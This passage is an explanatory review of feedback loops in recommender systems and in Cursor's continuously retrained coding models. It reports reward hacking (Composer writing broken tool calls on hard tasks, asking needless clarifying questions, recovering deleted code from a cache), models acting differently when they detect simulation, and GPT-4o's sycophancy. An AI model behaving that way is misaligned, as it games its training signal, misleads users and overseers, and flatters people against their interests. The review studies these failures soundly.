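Brennan and colleagues measured symbiosis bias in a simulation based on the one by Chaney and colleagues, with 100 users and 1,000 items. They tested pairs of recommenders against each other, including one that made random recommendations. In the worst cases, a pooled test overstated by a factor of nearly ten how often users would choose items under a recommender. Often one recommender benefited from exploration the other had done. All three remedies reduced the error in the main setting. Splitting users and items jointly reduced it the most, and clustering the least.

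Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes keeping all the data but weighting it differently for each version. Suppose each group supplies half the impressions, and 60% of the treatment's impressions are long videos, compared with 40% of the control's. A long-video impression then has a 60% chance of coming from the treatment. When training the treatment's model, the system weights each long-video impression by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each short-video impression by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. This raises the share of long videos in the pooled data from 50% to 60%, the same share as in the treatment's own data.

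Si tested this on a simulated video app that ranks videos by

α × (predicted chance of finishing) + (predicted viewing time)

The control used α = 10. The treatment used α = 9, which should favour long videos because people finish them less often. The first two columns below show errors in the measured change in the share of short videos over 100 simulated tests. The last column comes from another 100 tests in which both groups had the same settings, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

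| Training method | Average error (percentage points) | Standard deviation (percentage points) | False alarms in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| No retraining during the test | +1.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Split data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94 |
| Weighted data | +0.2 | 0.4 | 45 |

The positive error under pooling makes the treatment look more like the control than it would after a full launch. Freezing both models also leaves a large error, because neither can adapt to the data it produces. Weighting removes most of the error, although Brennan and colleagues warn that the probabilities it requires may be hard to estimate in a real system.

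Splitting the data has a small average error but makes individual tests unreliable. Each model drifts in its own direction, and everyone in a group gets recommendations from the same model. The usual significance test treats those users as independent, so it counts the drift as an effect of the treatment. Splitting also has a larger average error when the groups are unequal. With only 20% of users in the treatment group, the error was −1.9 points, about as large as with pooled data.

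### Evidence from live systems

Brennan and colleagues looked for the same interference in a live test on a large recommender. The company promoted recently published content in a randomly chosen group of countries, which made up 25% of the test. In the other countries, consumption of recent content rose more where tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. One would expect this if the shared model had learned from the treated users, but the evidence is a correlation, and countries with similar tastes may have followed the same trends for other reasons.

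*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that changes to ranking models at the games platform Roblox consistently produced larger gains after launch than in tests. Pinterest's engineers noticed the same thing. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and creators may also have adapted to the changes, so the size of the training effect is unknown.

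*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to measure the error directly in live ad auctions. The researchers first gave a new model all the traffic for two days, so that it could train only on its own data, and used it as the reference. They then ran it beside the old model for two days to create a mixed log, trained further models on different parts of that log, and compared those models with the reference for three days.

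The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference, 9.73 for a model trained on the pooled log, and 20.02 for one trained on a filtered log. The filter removed the old model's impressions where the new model would have bid less. The cost was also low, at 10.74, for a model trained only on the new model's share of the mixed log, which had no data from the old model to distort it. Having less data, or data from different days, might therefore explain much of the gap between the pooled-log model and the reference. The test also covered only one advertiser, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely.

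*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. For one week, the platform made randomly selected users more likely to see these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and they continued to use the app more for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed an unmet demand for celebrity videos, which the recommender then learned to satisfy.

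This explanation could hold without any change to the model's weights. If the same model served both groups, any change to its dense parameters or item embeddings would have affected both and largely cancelled out of the comparison. The lasting difference would then have come from something specific to the treated users, such as their viewing histories, their habits or their user embeddings, which are the only weights among the three.

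### Varying only the update interval

None of these experiments compares different update intervals or measures how soon new training data starts to affect recommendations. Tencent's test of a twenty-minute delay came closest, but it compared only two delays.

Engineers can separate the age of a model's weights from the freshness of its inputs. *X-split Argus* (2026) tested a model with fixed weights while continuing to update users' histories. The model's accuracy advantage over the production system still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. The test used recorded data, so the model couldn't influence what users did next.

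A live test could compare releasing new weights to the servers every minute, every hour and every day. Each group of users would have its own copy of the model, starting from the same weights and training continuously on that group's reactions. The copies would differ only in release interval, with the same step size and data memory. Users' histories and item statistics would update at the same speed in every group. Other groups would keep the original weights, to show how much change comes from inputs and habits alone. Repeating the test with a shorter data memory would show whether memory matters more than the interval, as the two-video illustration suggests.

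Each interval would need several separate groups, because Si's false alarms show how easily two identical models can diverge. Five groups for each of the three intervals, plus five with frozen weights, would take up 20% of the platform's users if each group had 1%.

To measure amplification, the company could briefly promote some videos at random, much as the sleep campaign did. For an hour, it could give 1,000 established videos 10% more impressions than 1,000 similar ones. If the promoted videos were getting 12% more impressions a day later, small leads would be growing by a factor of 1.2 over the day, whereas a lead of 3% would mean that they shrink. Comparing the remaining lead with that in the frozen groups would show how much of it depends on training. Using established videos would avoid the head start that a shorter delay gives new ones, as in Tencent's test.

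*Breaking the Loop* (2026), which describes live tests on YouTube Music, points out that a small experiment doesn't produce enough data to train a large ranking model. Starting each model from production weights would help, but it would still be hard to reproduce the speed of the full service's updates. If a model serves 1% of users and updates every minute, each update uses only as many reactions as the whole platform would get in 0.6 seconds. Its updates would be much noisier than those of a full service that also updates every minute, so the test might exaggerate the effect of chance. The company could check for this by repeating the test with larger groups.

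## Field evidence on what users see, choose and believe

Researchers outside the big platforms can't set a recommender's update interval and rarely know what it is, but they can record what a feed shows, what people choose from it and what those people believe afterwards. Even the platforms' own experiments usually cover only part of the loop from a recommender's outputs back to its weights.

### Ten podcasts that never changed

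*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2019 Spotify experiment on 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks, their home screens included a shelf of ten podcasts. The control group saw the ten most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country. The treatment group saw ten that a neural network had picked for each person from their music history and demographic details. Spotify fixed both groups' recommendations beforehand, so they couldn't learn from anyone's reactions. Spotify removed the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast.

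Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9%, mainly because 36% more people tried a podcast at all. To measure variety, the team calculated the entropy of each listener's podcast categories:

H = −Σ s꜀ ln s꜀

Here s꜀ is the share of the person's streams in category c. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their streams equally between comedy and news scores 0.69.

Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. This comparison may be biased because the personalised shelf also attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, and their tastes may have been narrower. The team therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened with either shelf, and found that their entropy also fell, by 0.07. A measure of how much listeners' categories differed from the average rose by 6%.

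Each person's listening became narrower, while listeners became less alike. The shopping simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues mostly produced the reverse, as did an earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that Holtz and colleagues discuss. The podcast experiment's control group probably explains some of the difference. Listeners in that group who shared an age group, gender and country all saw the same ten popular podcasts, so almost any personalised list would have made listeners less alike.

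The entropy figures are also based on very little listening, since the people personalisation attracted played about 1.5 podcasts each. A single podcast scores 0 if its maker gave it one category tag and 0.69 if it has two, so some of the fall may only mean that the recommended podcasts had fewer tags. The team acknowledges that it can't separate this effect from a real fall in diversity.

The experiment tested how recommendations affect what people choose, with the rest of the feedback loop switched off. It shows that personalisation can narrow what people play even when the model isn't retrained and gets no fresh inputs. Streams from other parts of the app, such as search and the user's library, also rose by 10.5% and became slightly less varied. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may change what people look for on their own. But if someone found a podcast on the shelf and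 later played it from their library, that stream would also count towards the increase. The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which is some evidence against a lasting change in taste.

### How soon a TikTok feed settles

European data law lets people request their own records from a platform, and 347 TikTok users donated theirs to researchers. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed the first 1,000 videos in the records of 220 of these users. They labelled a video "exploit" if it was connected to the user's earlier behaviour, for example by sharing a hashtag with one of the last 50 videos the user had liked or watched to the end. They labelled all other videos "explore".

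A little over half the videos counted as exploit, but some matches happen by chance. When the team shuffled videos between users, 20% still matched. For five automated accounts that behaved at random, 31% matched. Allowing for these chance matches, the team estimates that TikTok drew on users' known interests for 30% to 50% of videos.

The exploit share rose at first and was fairly stable after about 100 videos, or 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. The study is better evidence of steady personalisation after the first hour than of learning during it, because the share would rise at first even if TikTok learned nothing. The fifth video, for instance, can match only four earlier ones. The shuffled feeds showed an early rise too.

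Vombatkere and colleagues also conclude that likes and follows drive personalisation most. Users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of videos, compared with 3% for those with the least. Part of this gap arises because the exploit label depends on likes and follows.

A more recent audit with automated accounts, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), found a slower change. Accounts that liked videos saw a wide range of topics at first, and TikTok switched to strong exploitation only after about 1,000 videos, or more than eight hours of viewing at 30 seconds each. The audit also found that earlier results about TikTok were hard to reproduce, so neither 100 nor 1,000 videos should be treated as a fixed threshold for the app.

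Neither study varied or measured how often TikTok's weights change, and a feed can adapt within an hour through changes in the model's inputs, even if the weights stay fixed. Changes in shared weights probably contribute little to the results of audits with automated accounts, because a few accounts among all of TikTok's users can hardly move an item embedding or a dense parameter. If an account's feed changes in response to its own likes, the cause is almost certainly its recorded history or its own user embedding, and auditors can't tell which.

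### Bots that leave their user's path

People who watch a lot of far-right videos may do so because the recommender led them to the videos or because they went looking for them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They selected 125 viewing histories from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans. Of these histories, 93 came from people who watched mostly far-right news, though such histories made up only about 1% of the full sample.

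For each real person's viewing history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three each followed a simple rule: play the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage.

Over the following 60 videos, the accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those the real person had watched. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content.

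A second experiment measured how fast the recommendations adapt. Accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history, then switched to a centrist one. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

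These experiments observe how choices change later recommendations, but one limit for studying feedback is that the real person's viewing already reflected any effect earlier recommendations had on their tastes. The method counts that effect as the person's own preference, which is a form of algorithmic confounding. It measures what the recommender adds from then on and can't show how the person came to like far-right videos.

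Second, the accounts compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. If YouTube released some new weights once a day, an account would encounter two or three releases, while the real viewer would have encountered dozens. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that the compression changed YouTube's reactions much, though they can't rule it out. The compression matters more for a question about update speed than for theirs, because effects that build up over successive releases would have had almost no time to appear.

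### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Evidence on what people believe is more mixed than evidence on what they see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first instead of the usual ranking during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

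*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The team randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 24% used the chronological feed, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who kept their earlier feed.

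| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

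All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

The last row suggests why switching the algorithm off did so little. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and people who saw it followed a larger number of conservative accounts. They kept following those accounts after switching it off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that after the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't.

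This feedback loop runs through the accounts a user follows, so it could happen however often the model's weights are updated, even if they never changed. The result also suggests that the Facebook and Instagram study may have started too late to capture this effect, since its participants kept any accounts the old ranking had led them to follow.

Some of the asymmetry may come from differences between the people in each group. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average. The team could adjust for that, but not for traits it hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

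### Weak influence, or too little time?

Small effects on attitudes could mean that feeds have little influence on what people believe. The best support for this comes from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), gives details of three of them, with 7,851 people. The team built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, people chose from four more. For some people, most of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split between the two sides.

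The one-sided suggestions changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their opinions. The experiment covered more of the feedback loop than most studies do, because each choice determined the next suggestions and the team then measured beliefs. However, no model was learning from the clicks. Since the one-sided version was more slanted than YouTube's own recommendations, the small effect is good evidence against the claim that a short run of recommendations can radicalise an ordinary viewer.

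The other reading is that such studies are too short. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before the survey. The 2023 version states that the design doesn't address long-term exposure, and that academic experiments can't feasibly detect very small effects. Suppose a feed cooled people's feelings towards the other party by 0.05 points a week on a 100-point scale. The change would be 2.6 points after a year but only 0.35 points after seven weeks, and a study of about a thousand people can easily have a margin of error of two points.

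Short studies can detect some effects, though. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024 that used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' X feeds. The feeds were left unchanged for the first three days, and 1,256 people completed the study. One group saw 91% fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes than its control group, and its members' feelings towards the other party became 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. Another group saw 23% more such posts, and its members' feelings became 2.5 points cooler. Both estimates are uncertain, with the first ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 points.

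A week can therefore be long enough if the feed changes the right content. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that changing the ideological mix often does little, while reducing hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also warns against generalising from the most heated part of an election campaign. The study measured feelings no later than the day after it ended, so the change may not have lasted.

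Whether training would amplify such posts depends on how they affect engagement. In the 2024 version, reordering the feed had no significant effect on engagement, and hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones. But The Decoder reports that in the later published study, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If so, a recommender trained on engagement would tend to learn to show more hostile posts, and with a shorter update lag it would learn this sooner. The experiment couldn't test this, because the extension reordered posts only after X had ranked them.

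Both readings may be partly right. Feeds seem to modestly influence people's feelings and views on current issues within weeks, while party identity didn't change in seven weeks on X. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's authors works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. Like A/B tests with pooled data, these experiments miss any effect that reaches both groups. For example, a platform's training might encourage politicians and creators to post more hostile material, which users in both groups would see.

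### Retraining TikTok on American data

TikTok's US operation has announced a change to its training data that outsiders might be able to study. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a staff memo saying that a new joint venture would retrain the algorithm on US users' data. ByteDance completed the deal in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the retraining would use only US data. In a statement published by the investor Silver Lake, the venture said it "will retrain, test, and update" the algorithm and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. All three sources describe a plan, so they can't show what retraining does to people's feeds.

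A careful audit could compare feeds from before and after such a change if someone had recorded the earlier ones. It would test the effect of different training data, but would reveal little about update lag unless the venture changed only the release schedule. Retraining on US data also would not remove the old algorithm's influence, because American users' past likes and skips were reactions to videos it had chosen.

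## Cursor's coding models: the same loop with a language model

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has trained two language models on its users' reactions and released new versions of them several times a day. Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing items, these models write their own output. Cursor trains them with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. The reward comes from what programmers do after they receive an output.

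### Tab learns when to stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If it is confident enough, it shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions are distracting, so the model should stay silent when it can't tell what someone will do. One solution is a second model that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides weak suggestions, as GitHub's Copilot appears to have done in 2022. Cursor instead built the threshold into the reward. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of

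0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it is worth showing only if p is above 25%. The production reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains the model with a policy-gradient method. The policy π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ takes action a (a particular suggestion, or silence) in situation s, the current state of the code. Training moves the weights in the direction

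∇J(θ) = average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

where R is the reward for one action and J is the average reward. In practice, the model makes a suggestion, the user reacts, and training makes that suggestion more likely if the reward was positive or less likely if it was negative. Nobody has to specify the right suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25, so rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The main improvement was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions, which is useful but doesn't show that the model got better at predicting code.

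### Why old reactions lose their value

Recommendation companies update quickly mostly because tastes and catalogues change, whereas Cursor does so because of the policy-gradient formula it trains with. The formula averages over actions by the model being trained, but after one update, all the logged suggestions come from the previous version. To get on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version being trained, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people react. Jain says that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

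Engineers can reweight old data, much as Bottou and colleagues did with Bing's ad logs, but this becomes difficult for long outputs. If an update makes each token (a word or part of a word) in a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Reweighting would then make a few answers dominate the training data.

The release interval therefore limits how fast the model can learn. With one training step per release, a two-hour interval allows twelve steps a day, while a daily release allows one. A mistake in the reward could also affect twelve times as many updates a day.

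### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It takes a request, then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first trains it in simulated coding sessions, starting from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that simulations represent the computer well but the user badly. Models can also behave differently when they detect a simulation, according to Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Cursor therefore continues training on real use, in a cycle with four steps:

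1. The editor records users' reactions to the current version, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software turns the reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Cursor releases it if the results show no significant decline.

The cycle takes about five hours. Users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Judging by Cassano's interview with Sequoia Capital, sending changed weights to distant servers usually takes less than a minute, so sending them faster would hardly shorten the update lag, as at Weibo.

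Noise in user reactions makes the cycle hard to shorten. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and training can compare the attempts, but with a real user it gets only one. If that user is unhappy, the answer may have been bad or the task may have been unusually hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches of reactions, and Cassano says its processors spend a lot of time idle. He also expects the cycle to lengthen again as agents take on longer tasks and users return to them less often.

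In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, live training made the agent's edits stay in the codebase 2.28% more often. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delay by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues give no error bars, number of users or test length, so it's hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are.

### Broken calls and needless questions

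Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a set format. Cursor originally dropped examples with invalid calls from the training data. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to write invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

Even when broken calls are dropped from training, the remaining examples can change how often the model makes them. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure a reward of −1. On a hard task where a valid call leads to success 20% of the time, its average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training makes valid calls less likely. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, a valid call earns 0.8 on average, so broken calls become rarer. The model could therefore learn to break calls mainly on hard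 tasks without planning to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

In the second exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept favouring more of them, and the editing rate fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

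A fixed penalty for bad edits wouldn't explain a continuing fall. Under Tab's simplified reward, for example, the model drops suggestions below the 25% threshold and keeps the rest. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Composer's reward differed, but it may have compared edits with a moving average. Suppose the model makes four kinds of edit equally often, and users keep them 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The average is 75%, so the two weaker kinds get negative scores and the model replaces them with questions, which score 0. The average for the remaining edits is now 85%, so the model also replaces the 80% kind, leaving only the safest edits.

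In this example, the share of edits that users keep rises from 75% to 90%, but the model makes only a quarter as many edits. The 2.28% improvement for Composer 1.5 would be more convincing if it were reported alongside the editing rate. The fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence that the improvement didn't come from making fewer edits, since people would probably complain about needless questions.

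### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because there can be flaws in how the system collects reactions or turns them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with, because real users want working code, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each exploit therefore reveals a flaw in the training system that developers can fix.

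A programmer who runs faulty code may find a problem that a simulated test missed. But programmers can reveal only the problems they notice. If an edit contains a hidden security flaw, they may keep it, and the system will count it as a success.

Users' reactions also help only if the system interprets them correctly, and in both exploits it didn't. Broken calls probably annoyed the people who received them, but Cursor discarded those examples. Needless questions may have annoyed people too, but the reward still favoured questions. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the second exploit but don't say how Cursor found the first.

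Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild deleted features. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed a software interface by decompiling Java code. Cursor's monitoring tools helped engineers find and diagnose both exploits without reactions from users.

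The tests before release are another safeguard, but like Ekko's rollback system, they could miss a slow decline. If a new version came out every five hours and the editing rate fell by 1% with each one, the rate would be 29% lower after a week, though no version would look much worse than the one before.

### Users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with a much slower release cycle. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

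Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the positive results from users. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours.

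The ratings may not have been the only cause. In its early assessment, OpenAI said several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. At Cursor's fastest rate, Composer would go through more than 300 versions in ten weeks. A slow cycle with several kinds of testing therefore doesn't prevent this sort of failure. A faster cycle might not have corrected it either, because more ratings from people who liked agreeable answers would have trained the model to agree even more. The change might also have been harder to notice in hundreds of small steps.

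The episode supports part of Cursor's argument, since a problem that testing had missed showed up within three days of real use. But OpenAI's staff had to recognise the problem and decide that the favourable test results were misleading. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could reduce the incentive to flatter, but it means waiting longer for feedback, and a longer horizon can create incentives to steer users.

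### Other models that learn from use

An open-source project has copied the Tab method, although it did not have enough users to test it properly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a version for the coding assistant Continue. This version counts a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if they make another edit or let ten seconds pass.

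In the experiment, another language model replaced the users and scored each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model from the same family with about 21 times as many parameters scored 6.5. This shows that the method can improve a model when the judge stays the same, though the model may have partly learned the judge's preferences. The experiment provides little evidence about how the loop would work with human users.

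Other companies are applying the idea outside coding. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory sells a platform for retraining open models on feedback from their use. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train models for analysing contracts and valuing businesses. AIgazine reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 has a weekly cycle of collecting user feedback, learning from it and running A/B tests before release. This secondhand account is weak evidence about how xAI trains the model.

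### What carries over from recommenders

Cursor's models share two of recommenders' main problems. They can't learn from suggestions they never make, just as a recommender can't learn from videos it never shows. They also learn mainly from quick reactions. If Cursor trains only on reactions to the current version, a five-hour cycle can reward the model for an edit that lasts a few hours, even though a bug in that edit may take weeks to appear. Advertising companies can use late purchases to correct a click model's estimates, but if a bug appears after a week, Cursor could have released more than 30 newer versions of Composer by then, and the reaction would no longer be on-policy.

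In Monolith, a burst of likes can quickly change one video's embedding, but Composer has no separate embedding for each user or item, and every update adjusts weights that all users share. A few chance reactions therefore have less influence among billions of tokens. However, a mistake in the reward can affect everyone's code, and a habit the model learns from Python programmers may carry over to people who use other languages.

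A language model can produce behaviour that its designers never thought to test, such as deliberately broken tool calls, whereas a recommender can only rearrange its catalogue (although creators may change what they add to it). Testing before release is therefore more valuable for Composer than for a recommender, but it is also less likely to cover everything that could go wrong.

A small lead may also grow differently. Suppose two software libraries are equally good, and Composer chooses library A 51% of the time. A recommender with a loop gain above 1 would increase that lead. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the average change in the log-odds of choosing A is proportional to

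a(1 − a)(r_A − r_B)

where a is A's share of the choices, and r_A and r_B are the average rewards for using each library. If users are equally happy with both, the average change is zero and the lead doesn't grow, apart from random variation.

But Composer's edits become part of people's projects. As more projects use library A, programmers may prefer new code that uses it too, which would raise r_A above r_B and make the lead grow. Composer would also read more files that use A, and might choose A again even if its weights never changed. This loop would depend on codebases changing, which could take months, so updating the weights every few hours might do little to speed it up. Neither Jain nor Jackson and colleagues report measuring such an effect.
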